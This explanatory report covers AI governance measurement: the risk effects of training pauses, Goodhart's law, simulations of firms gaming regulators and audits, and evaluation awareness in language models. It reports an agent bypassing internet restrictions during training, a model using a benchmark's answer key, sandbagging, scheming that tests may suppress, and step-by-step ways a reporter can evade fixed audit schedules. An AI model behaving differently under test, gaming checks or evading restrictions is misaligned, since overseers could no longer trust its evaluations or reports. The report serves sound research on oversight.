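### When a delay reduces risk

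Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). As Gan summarises the essay, slowing capability gains could allow a year or two to align models with their developers' intentions, understand how they work and test them. Amodei also argues that current models have made safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but points out that a regulator cannot quantify it.

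The opposing argument is that if a delay produces no lasting protection, the dangerous step is just as dangerous when it comes, and existing systems create state hazard in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, setting fixed shares of computing power for safety research and customers would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. Requiring companies to do capability research with models that are 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because this rule adds most of its delay late in the period, when systems are most dangerous.

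Gan derives a condition for choosing between these arguments. It applies to a short pause after which development resumes along the same path:

**hazard saved per month of pause = m × A − w**

A pause reduces risk if m × A is greater than w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current system in use. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so a one-month pause reduces cumulative hazard by a net 0.117. This reduction shrinks as development proceeds, and from month 15.9 a pause adds risk. By then the current system is dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

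The two arguments can therefore each be correct at different times. But pausing earlier is not always better, because stronger models may make safety research more productive and knowledge gained from weak models may lose its value. Gan finds that the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2 if productivity rises threefold and 50% of early knowledge is lost. The probability of catastrophe is then 27%, slightly lower than the 30% for an immediate pause.

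Growing computing power complicates the condition, because a company that stops for a year can advance faster when it resumes. In the scenario, an immediate 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability. The benefit of the immediate pause depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If catching up quickly were disproportionately dangerous, even that pause could increase the risk.

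Waiting can also prolong exposure to threats unrelated to existing AI. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment work would reduce the risk from superintelligent AI by about one percentage point. He calls this estimate very uncertain, and it assumes that alignment would take about 50 years to solve from 2022. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points of extinction risk a year, so they are no reason to hurry. But an aligned superintelligence might also protect people from engineered diseases and other new technologies, and if those added more than one percentage point of risk a year, delay would increase the total risk.

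### When a rival does not slow down

A company or country can reduce its own risk while total risk rises. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the model. This country starts six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It learns partly from the leader's progress, and its safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

If the leader adopts a monthly risk ceiling, the probability that its own systems cause a catastrophe, considered alone, falls from 75% to 65%. But if the rival keeps racing, the probability of a catastrophe from either country rises from 80% to 97%. A regulator who reported only domestic risk would therefore record an improvement. The ceiling slows the leader mainly at high levels of capability, which gives the rival time to reach the same levels with less safety knowledge. More of the danger then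 comes from the rival's systems.

Other policies do better, but the results depend heavily on what happens after one country finishes:

| Leader's policy while the rival races | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Global risk if both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for capability research | 87% | 97% |
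| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The first column assumes, as Gan acknowledges, that whoever finishes first can make the other country's AI safe, perhaps by intervening. Without that assumption, the 12-month pause hardly reduces the total, because the rival's dangerous advance still happens.

The same assumption matters when both countries agree to pause. If the first country to finish ends the danger, a 24-month mutual pause with continued safety research prevents most of the harm, leaving a global risk of 7%. If it does not, the risk is 79%, and much of the harm arrives later.

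A mutual pause also becomes harder to maintain as both countries' computing power grows. The rival would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's example, deterring cheating becomes too expensive after month 18.9. If the countries also agreed to match their safety research and verified it, this would be delayed until month 25.5. The dates depend on invented values for what each government gains and pays, so only the direction in which they move is informative.

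A later arrival date for AI with general human-level abilities is not in itself a sign of lower risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build such AI. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market.

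### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This form of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), the pause covered training to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

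The dates show that the companies were willing to interrupt some work, and roughly for how long. To judge how far the pauses delayed more capable models, an outsider would also need to know the schedule the companies would otherwise have followed, and whether staff and computing power moved to other capability research in the meantime.

The effect on risk is even harder to establish, because the benefit of a two-week pause depends on how much useful safety research is done during it. If Gan's assumed productivity applied to the whole industry, two weeks of safety research at the usual level would remove about 4% of later hazard, and a 75% probability of catastrophe would fall to about 74%. If every company used all its computing power for safety research during those weeks, the probability would fall to about 71%. If the research produced nothing of lasting value, the benefit would be close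 to zero.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The August pause had therefore not eliminated such behaviour, but it may have made it rarer. Finding out would require comparing the number of such incidents per training run before and after the pause, for models of similar capability.

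OpenAI then announced a broader pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition is more relevant to risk than a fixed number of weeks, because it ties the end of the pause to protection. But OpenAI would judge its own confidence, so a published restart date would show only that the company considered the condition met.

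## How organisations improve a reported figure without reducing risk

In the payments example, the published count was a reasonable guide to fraud until companies began recording frauds as customer error. Any company that produces its own safety figures could reclassify incidents in a similar way.

One can separate gaming from real improvement by asking whether the action would still lower the probability or severity of harm if nobody published the figure. A safeguard that blocks fraudulent payments passes this test because it protects customers whether or not a regulator counts those payments. The company's motive does not matter, so the safeguard passes even if it was installed only to avoid a fine, and relabelling fraud losses fails even if the company does it in good faith.

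*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, lists several ways firms respond to rules that become stricter as assessed risk rises. They may reduce their formal exposure to the rules instead of their impact, move functions to another organisation or country, pass risk on to downstream users, or replace a regulated practice with a similar but less visible one. For example, a developer might remove a risky feature from its product and let business customers add it back, which would improve the developer's record without reducing the danger to the people affected. The paper treats these responses as rational under competition, so regulators should expect them even from firms that are not unusually deceptive.

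In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González of the Santander AI Lab gave a language model 300 invented bank cases and a written policy. The model could approve a case, decline it, or defer it to a human reviewer, who would need to know what information was missing and why it mattered. In 27% of its deferrals, the model gave too little of this information to be useful, for instance by writing only that a complex case needed further review.

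The researchers then added controls outside the model, including fixed rules that decided about a third of the cases. The share of empty deferrals fell to 7.4%. However, the scoring method gave full marks to any deferral written by a fixed rule, because the rule's template cited the exact threshold. Of the deferrals the model still wrote, about 41% were empty. These figures imply that the model wrote only about 18% of all deferrals, so the headline rate improved because fixed rules now wrote most of them.

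This could still be a real improvement if the templates help human reviewers. A trial with reviewers could test that, but the score cannot, because the templates would get full marks whether or not they helped. The original 27% is also uncertain, because the model deferred so few cases under the written policy that the fall to 7.4% was not statistically significant.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

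Goodhart's law covers more than deliberate gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a metric can fail to track the goal behind it. Only one of these, the adversarial form, requires someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting the highest scores also selects the luckiest errors. | A regulator licenses the ten models with the best results on a noisy safety test, and most are less safe than their scores suggest. |
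| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. | Models that refuse more harmful requests are usually safer, but one that refuses nearly everything also withholds first-aid advice. |
| Causal | A regulator acts on something that accompanies safety without causing it. | Companies with large safety teams have fewer accidents and publish longer safety reports, so a regulator requires longer reports. |
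| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the metric. | Payment companies record frauds as customer error. |

Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact metric, but it is usually mild. Suppose real differences in safety and errors in the test are unrelated and vary by the same amount. A model that scores 20 points above average is then, on average, 10 points safer than average, so a regulator that chooses it still gains some safety. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making, describes this as the easiest form of error to deal with, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount the score.

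Extremal error is harder to anticipate. A regulator can estimate the usual size of a test's errors from ordinary models, but those models provide little evidence about where test scores will stop tracking risk.

The causal form also arises when developers train AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies training a model against an automated judge of quality, gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, the judge may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

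Incentives can even lead people to exploit a metric that nobody was exploiting before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. If a regulator paid a bounty for each security flaw found in an AI system, developers might leave flaws in place until they could collect the money.

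### Why effort moves to what is measured

An honest company can also neglect risk when people judge it by a single figure. Economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics thought they would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach the basic skills tested.

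The safety staff of an AI company can try to improve a published benchmark score or search for dangers that nobody has yet described. Outsiders can measure only the first activity, and time spent on one often leaves less time for the other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derived how strongly an employer should reward the measured task. If the employer can measure that task exactly and cannot measure the other at all, their formula reduces to

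**best reward = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × unmeasured work displaced)**

The last term is the number of hours of unmeasured work that staff give up for each extra hour of measured work. Suppose an hour of benchmark work is worth 10 and an hour of searching is worth 12. If each extra hour on the benchmark displaces half an hour of searching, the best reward is 10 − 6 = 4. If it displaces 0.9 hours, the best reward is 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, so any bonus for the benchmark does more harm than good, even though the benchmark contains no error.

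The two tasks can also support each other. A company that keeps better records of its model's behaviour to improve its benchmark score may find unknown dangers more easily. If each hour on the benchmark leads to an extra half hour of searching, the best reward rises to 16.

In the extreme case, staff can switch freely between measured and unmeasured tasks, so any bonus for measured work leads them to spend all their time on it. If the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus.

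This argument assumes that people do some unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. If a company would never search for unknown dangers anyway, a regulator's benchmark target cannot divert effort from that search. Targets are therefore most likely to do damage at companies that already do valuable work no one can measure.

When an organisation shifts effort to the danger a benchmark covers, the reported improvement can be real, but other dangers grow because fewer people are looking for them. The report calls this displacement. The benchmark alone cannot show whether total risk has fallen.

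Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has the rest. An AI company could give the tasks that are hard to measure to a separate team with no benchmark targets. Regulators might instead add more measurements. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for approving high-risk AI systems, would require a system to pass on each of several dimensions, so that high accuracy could not make up for poor human control. This would prevent a company from trading one measured quality for another, but the company could still shift effort away from qualities that none of the scores cover.

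A company can also meet one of these requirements without achieving its purpose. The same proposal gives the example of a classifier, such as one that screens job applicants, which its developers tune to select equal shares of each demographic group. The classifier can pass that test and still discriminate through characteristics closely related to group membership.

### When a target keeps working

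Mathematically, a measure need not fail when it becomes a target, although the popular wording of Goodhart's law suggests that it always does. If every measure did, there would be little point in judging governance by any figure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

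Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this work to errors that are related to the goal. They treat the metric as a sum, which for a safety score means

**reported score = real safety + error**

and ask what happens to real safety among systems with higher and higher scores. There are four possible outcomes:

- No Goodhart effect: the score remains informative, and real safety rises towards its maximum.
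- Benign: the score becomes less informative, but real safety still rises towards its maximum.
- Weak: real safety remains below some limit, however high the score.
- Strong: real safety falls towards its minimum as the score rises.

If safety and error both follow a bell curve, the outcome is benign as long as safety varies more than error does. At very high scores, the share of a score's excess over the average that reflects real safety is approximately

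**(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)**

where a is the variance of real safety, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is positive if safer systems also tend to have errors in their favour. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the share is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. With c = 1 it falls to 71%, because part of a high score is now error that comes along with safety. With c = −1 it rises to 100%.

Even in the benign case, a safety score can look as if it has stopped working. Systems that have all passed a very high threshold have nearly the same score, so the remaining differences are mostly error. A regulator should not use the score to rank these systems, but they are still safer on average than those that did not pass.

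The result can reverse if errors vary more than safety and the least safe systems have the largest errors in their favour. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −25%, so a higher score indicates a less safe system. This could happen if companies with dangerous products had the most to gain from finding loopholes and so found more of them.

Very large errors are a separate problem. For example, a fault in an automated test might award full marks to any model that produces a certain phrase. If such faults are much more common than a bell curve would predict, most of the highest scores will come from faults. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors also tend to occur where real safety is lowest. With one choice of parameters, doubling the required score cuts expected real safety to about a quarter.

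A target keeps working if differences in the score come mainly from differences in safety, very large errors are rare, and errors do not raise the scores of unsafe systems more than those of safe ones. These conditions must still hold after companies have responded to the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that nobody is trying to exploit the metric, but a company that searches for loopholes is looking for the errors that make a target fail.

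In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Maier, Maier and David argue, more pessimistically, that the strong form is a plausible default when developers train general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down human preferences in full, so a training objective always omits some of them, and errors can grow in any direction it omits. Nobody can know in advance how large these errors will become or when further training will start to do harm. The authors conclude that developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise their systems.

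Not knowing how often large errors occur justifies caution, but it is not evidence that they are common. The mathematical results also cover only particular distributions. In governance, the pessimistic view is harder to dismiss when nobody can measure the harm directly. A survey of bank customers can count frauds, so a regulator can find out when the reported count stops tracking the actual number, but nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened.

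### Firms that learn a machine-readable rule

Two simulations from 2026 examine how gaming might develop under continuing supervision. The researchers invented the companies, their options and the data, so the simulations can show only that certain rules and behaviour are enough to produce gaming, and which countermeasures work under the same assumptions. Field studies are needed to show how common gaming is among real companies, including AI developers.

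In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated regulation written as computer code. Firms can test their conduct against such rules automatically, which should reduce accidental violations. It also makes it easier to find out exactly how much risk the rules allow.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. In every period, each firm chooses one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The riskier strategies generally cost less and do more harm. Firms learn from experience which strategies are profitable, and they copy successful competitors. The regulator sets a limit on risk, initially 0.58 on a scale where higher is worse.

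The main outcome is the share of firms that are inside the limit but within 0.045 of it. One version of this figure uses firms' actual conduct, and the other uses the enforcement signal, which is the regulator's noisy estimate of that conduct. A clearer rule makes the signal less noisy, so more firms may appear close to the limit even if none has changed its behaviour.

The table gives averages over the last 72 periods of 30 runs. The last column adds countermeasures that are explained below.

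| Outcome | Vague rule | Machine-readable rule | Machine-readable rule with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with actual conduct just inside the limit | 0.367 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Firms with an enforcement signal just inside the limit | 0.281 | 0.403 | 0.373 |
| Firms over the limit | 0.223 | 0.271 | 0.211 |
| Detections of firms over the limit | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| All interventions by the regulator | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.098 |
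| Harm to consumers | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.177 |

With the machine-readable rule, the share of firms just inside the limit rose by 0.044 in actual conduct and by 0.122 in the enforcement signal. An official who saw only the signal would have overestimated the change in behaviour almost threefold. Some firms did move closer to the limit, so better measurement explains only part of the increase.

Under the new rule, detections fell by 11%, from 0.046 to 0.041, while harm rose by 15%, from 0.175 to 0.202, and more firms were over the limit. A regulator that judged the rule by its enforcement record would have reported better compliance while compliance was getting worse.

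The cause of the extra harm is less clear. In He's model, a machine-readable rule makes the signal more precise, but it also helps firms adjust faster, makes enforcement more visible and makes competitors easier to copy. When only the signal's precision changed, 0.376 of firms were just inside the limit and harm was 0.179, close to the results for the vague rule. The model also links machine-readable rules directly to the harm that loopholes cause, so part of the increase may come from that assumption and not from anything the firms learned.

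### Random audit margins and an outcome check

The first countermeasure was a regulator that adjusted the limit and the number of audits over time. By itself, this reduced harm only slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194, and left almost as many firms close to the limit, because firms adjusted as the rule changed.

He then added random audit margins and an outcome check, without increasing the expected number of audits. The random margins made it harder for a firm to know how close it could come to the limit without attracting attention. The outcome check let the regulator intervene when there were signs of actual harm, even if the firm was formally within the limit, though the information about harm was noisy and sometimes late.

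Together the countermeasures reduced harm to 0.177, close to the 0.175 under the vague rule, so they roughly cancelled the extra harm from the machine-readable rule. With the countermeasures in place, 38% of firms were just inside the limit. About 80% of firms still used strategies close to the limit or beyond it, down from 87%, and shifting to a loophole became slightly more common.

To find out which feature mattered, He removed them one at a time in a smaller set of 12 runs:

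| Design | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|
| Both features | 0.177 |
| Without random audit margins | 0.179 |
| Without the outcome check | 0.197 |
| One third more audits, but neither feature | 0.196 |

The outcome check accounted for nearly all of the effect. This makes sense because a firm can learn where a limit is and stay within it without reducing harm, but it is harder to satisfy a check on harm that way. The outcome check depends on the regulator's information, though, so it could work for payment fraud, where losses appear within weeks, but not for a catastrophe that gives no warning.

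Detections fell in this comparison, from 0.041 to 0.037, as they had when the machine-readable rule replaced the vague one. Harm rose in one case and fell in the other, so the regulator could not have told from the number of detections which change had helped.

### A benchmark for gaming audits

The second simulation models a company that repeatedly reports on itself while an auditor checks some of the reports. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) bases this setting on European rules that require companies to keep monitoring or reporting on their AI systems and large online platforms after release.

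The simulation has 12 reporting rounds, numbered 0 to 11, which represent six years of reports made every six months. Each round has a true figure between 0 and 1, such as the share of harmful posts that a platform removes correctly, and a higher figure is better for the company. The company reports a figure and the number of cases it is based on, up to 1,000.

Burnat and Davidson tested five reporting strategies. The last column of the table gives the average round of first detection when the auditor checks every third round. Runs with no detection are counted as 12.

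| Strategy | What the company reports | First detection |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The true figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Drift | The true figure plus 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Cherry-picking | The highest of five estimates | 2.7 |
| Attrition | If the true figure is below 0.40, that figure plus 0.05, based on 100 cases instead of 1,000 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | The true figure in audited rounds, and the true figure plus 0.05 in all others | Never |

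(The row for attrition comes from runs in which the true figure was low enough to trigger it every time.)

Delay did not help the company on average, because the true figure was as likely to rise as to fall. It would help a company more if its system were steadily getting worse.

The auditor could follow one of five policies:

- One-shot: audit round 5 only.
- Periodic: audit rounds 2, 5, 8 and 11.
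- Scheduled random: pick four rounds at random and announce them in advance.
- Minimum sample: audit on the periodic schedule, and also flag any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases.
- Escalation: audit rounds 4 and 8, but audit every later round once a reported figure differs from the true one by more than 0.04.

In an audited round, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if

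**|reported − true| > 1.96 × √(reported × (1 − reported) ÷ cases)**

The right-hand side allows for the chance error that arises when a company examines only some of its cases. This error tends to be larger when the company examines fewer cases. With the factor 1.96, the error in an honest report exceeds the allowance about 5% of the time.

Suppose the true figure is 0.45 and the company reports 0.50. With 1,000 cases, the threshold is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000), or 0.031. The misreport of 0.05 is larger, so the auditor flags it. With 100 cases, the threshold rises to 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100), or 0.098, so the same misreport is within the range of honest error and the auditor accepts it.

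### Two ways to escape detection

Burnat and Davidson prove that a company can escape any policy that fixes its audit rounds in advance and relies only on this rule. There are two cases, depending on whether the auditor checks every round.

If the auditor leaves out at least one round and the company knows which:

1. The company reports the true figure, based on 1,000 cases, in every audited round.
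2. The difference between the reported and true figures is then zero in each of those rounds, so the rule never flags a report.
3. In a round without an audit, the company adds 0.05. Nobody compares that report with the truth.
4. The company has therefore misreported without any chance of detection.

If the auditor checks every round:

1. The company bases every report on 100 cases and adds 0.05 to the true figure.
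2. For a reported figure near 0.50, the threshold is 0.098.
3. The difference is always 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the rule never flags a report.
4. The company has therefore misreported in every round, although the auditor checked them all.

The second proof holds only if the threshold is at least 0.05. The threshold shrinks when the reported figure is close to 0 or 1, but with 100 cases it is at least 0.05 for any reported figure between about 0.07 and 0.93.

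More frequent audits help against off-audit drift but not against attrition. In the simulation, the gap that attrition produced triggered the escalation policy, which increased the number of audits from two to eight. The policy still never flagged a report, because the gap was within the allowance each time. Off-audit drift never triggered escalation, because the company was honest in the rounds that could have led to more audits.

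A stricter rule would catch more misreporting but also wrongly flag more honest companies. Even with 1,000 cases per report, four audits under the periodic policy wrongly flagged an honest company at least once in 16.5% of runs. A standard correction for repeated tests reduced this to 4%, but the auditor then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to detect cherry-picking.

### Minimum samples

The minimum-sample rule caught attrition at the first audit, in round 2. None of the other four policies caught it within the 12 rounds. The rule works because it removes the company's control over the size of the allowance. For a reported figure of 0.50, a misreport of 0.05 exceeds the threshold with at least 385 cases, so a minimum of 500 leaves a margin.

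However, the rule also flags every honest company with fewer than 500 cases to report, such as a small AI developer with only 200 users in the relevant group. The number of cases alone cannot show whether a company has left people out or never had more to include, so Burnat and Davidson suggest looking at how that number changes over time. A fall from 1,000 cases to 100 just as results got worse would be more suspicious than a constant 100.

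A regulator could also accept weak evidence but impose stricter requirements on companies that submit it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes safety buffers for AI companies, an idea borrowed from financial regulation. A company that did less testing would have to hold a larger buffer, so it could not lower its requirement by avoiding tests. The paper describes this protection as partial and still treats gaming of the buffer metrics as the proposal's most important structural weakness.

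### Private audit schedules

Off-audit drift depends on the company knowing the schedule, so Burnat and Davidson repeated the scheduled-random policy without announcing the rounds. The company knew that the auditor would check four of the 12 reports, but not which four.

They tried two strategies that a company could use without this knowledge. In the first, the company added 0.05 to every report. In the second, it guessed four rounds, reported honestly in those and added 0.05 in the remaining eight. The auditor caught both strategies in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first and 2.1 for the second.

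This result depends on how often the company misreports. A company that guesses which four rounds will be checked, and misreports in all the others, escapes only if it picks the right combination out of 495. A more cautious company that misreports only once has a one-in-three chance of being checked in that round, so it escapes about 67% of the time. With two misreports it escapes about 42% of the time, and with three about 25%. A private schedule is therefore much better at catching persistent misreporting than a single false report at an important moment, such as just before a licensing decision.

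Detecting a misreport also does not correct the reports that nobody checked. In the simulation, the company keeps its strategy after the auditor catches it. With 0.05 added to every report, the eight unaudited rounds contained as much misreporting under the private schedule as under the public one. In practice, a fine or a requirement to correct earlier reports might change this, but the simulation includes neither.

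Keeping the audit schedule secret would not be enough to stop attrition either, because a report based on 100 cases can pass an audit in any round. An auditor would need a secret schedule to deal with unaudited rounds and some minimum standard of evidence to deal with small samples. Burnat and Davidson did not test these two measures together. They also assumed that the auditor learns the exact truth in every audited round, whereas a real auditor may have to rely on records the company has selected.

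## When the tested model behaves differently under test

Unlike Burnat and Davidson's simulated auditor, someone who tests an AI model cannot count on learning the true figure, because the model's behaviour can depend on the test. A language model processes everything in its input, including any signs that the situation is artificial, and those signs can change what it does.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is testing it. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. Evaluation awareness can distort a test result in either direction. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, note that a model may behave well because it recognises a safety test, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

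### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, defined a measure of how far behaviour in tests departs from behaviour in ordinary use:

**Evaluation Differential = P_T − P_D**

P_T is a model's score for some behaviour under test-like conditions, and P_D is its score for that behaviour in deployment. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in a test and 70% in deployment, its differential for refusal (P_T − P_D) is +20 percentage points.

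Measuring how differently a model behaves under test requires the same version of the model, equivalent tasks and the same scoring rule in both settings. Only the context should differ, such as the instructions the model receives, the layout of the messages and the tools it can use. If the judge is stricter in one setting, part of the measured difference will come from the judge. The difference is also separate for each behaviour, so a small difference in mathematics is no evidence of a small one in deception.

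A model's behaviour can change with its setting even when it does not detect that it is being tested. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models the same eleven tasks in several forms, from chat questions about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. Each task contained a hazard that the instruction did not mention. In one, the model had to clear away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models acted unsafely in 14% of episodes in the simplest chat version and 47% with the simulated arm. The rate rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while the three models with closed weights showed no measurable increase. The gap is not an Evaluation Differential, because all these conditions were tests. But a company that tested DeepSeek's model only in chat would have badly underestimated its risk as a robot controller.

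### Why an average cannot reveal the differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues use two imaginary models to prove that an average score cannot identify the differential. Half of each model's trials take place under test-like conditions and half under ordinary ones. A score of 1 means the model always behaves safely, and 0 means it never does.

| Model | Test-like conditions | Ordinary use | Average | Differential |
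|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Model A is always safe in tests and never safe in use, while model B is safe half the time in both. Both models average 0.5, so anyone who sees only that average cannot tell them apart. More trials would make the average more precise but would not distinguish the models.

An average over test-like and ordinary trials can still limit how large the differential is. If a model misbehaves in 5% of all trials, and half the trials reflect ordinary use, the rate in ordinary use can be at most 10%. A benchmark made up entirely of test-like trials sets no such limit, because its score is P_T, which is compatible with any value of P_D.

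### How a differential can reverse a verdict

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of its tests, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A company claims that the rate in ordinary use is no higher than 10%, and the test seems to support this with room to spare. But if tests suppress scheming and the differential is −20 points, the rate in use is

**P_D = P_T − differential = 5% − (−20%) = 25%**

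The true rate is then two and a half times the limit. The claim fails with any differential below 5 − 10 = −5 points. Vishwarupe and colleagues assumed the −20 points for illustration and did not measure it in any model.

They also propose a standardised version, so that people can compare behaviours scored on different scales. It divides the differential by the typical spread of the scores. If each trial counts as 1 when the model schemes and 0 when it does not, the spread in this example is

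**√((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.34**

and the standardised differential is −0.20 ÷ 0.34, or about −0.58. (Their formula adds a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by a number near zero.) Researchers conventionally call an effect of that size medium, yet here it separates a model within the limit from one far outside it. The unstandardised figure is more useful to a regulator, because it is in the same units as the limit.

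### Which safety claims survive

A single success in a test is enough to show that a model has a capability, such as writing a working cyberattack, even if the model behaves differently elsewhere. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because models sometimes underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

Even when a model succeeds on a test, the result needs to be described accurately. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, and used its answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the score then reflected both research ability and exploitation of the benchmark. The model could still produce the answers under those conditions, but the score no longer measured how well it would research a question for an ordinary user.

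Claims that a model rarely does something are much more vulnerable to differences between test and use, because they depend on how often the model does it in ordinary use. Such a claim may still be sound if independent evidence shows that the test makes the behaviour more likely than ordinary use does. For example, if a test provokes a model to lie more than its users would, a 5% rate of lying in the test is an upper limit for ordinary use. If nobody knows whether the model lies more in the test or in ordinary use, the 5% rate applies only to the test.

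Nobody can estimate the differential when a test problem has no everyday version to compare it with, as with some competition problems. In such cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would label a claim about ordinary use undetermined and ask the tester to state what evidence would settle it.

### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

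The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each closed-weight family scored highest. These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then act differently.

The choice of transcripts affected the measurement. In a separate comparison of six models, all six rated the real transcripts produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model had written a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. A study that took its real conversations mostly from one company's models could therefore rank models' awareness incorrectly.

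Models that appear to recognize a test are sometimes only recognizing its format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open-weight models could tell tests from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. When some real requests were made to look like exam questions and some test questions like casual chat, the best result fell to 0.622. One of Google's models, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance. This matters more for claims about what models understand than for the validity of a test, because a model that behaves differently whenever a prompt looks like an exam will still produce misleading scores.

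### Stated and internal awareness

Developers often track test awareness by measuring how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, compares this rate in safety tests with the rate in real traffic, on the reasoning that a much higher rate in the tests would suggest that the scenarios are contrived. The two rates were similar for most of the tests. The report adds that when a model doesn't mention being tested, this is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

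The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a clear example of this in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card, the document where a developer reports its test results.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions in which the model mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
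| Correct choice of which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognition of a single interaction as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newest model was the best at recognising tests, even though the models' remarks about being tested had fallen by about four fifths. A low rate of such remarks can therefore itself be a misleading headline metric.

Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's activations, the numbers it computes before it produces words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate these into text. One copy of the model writes an explanation of a set of activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction.

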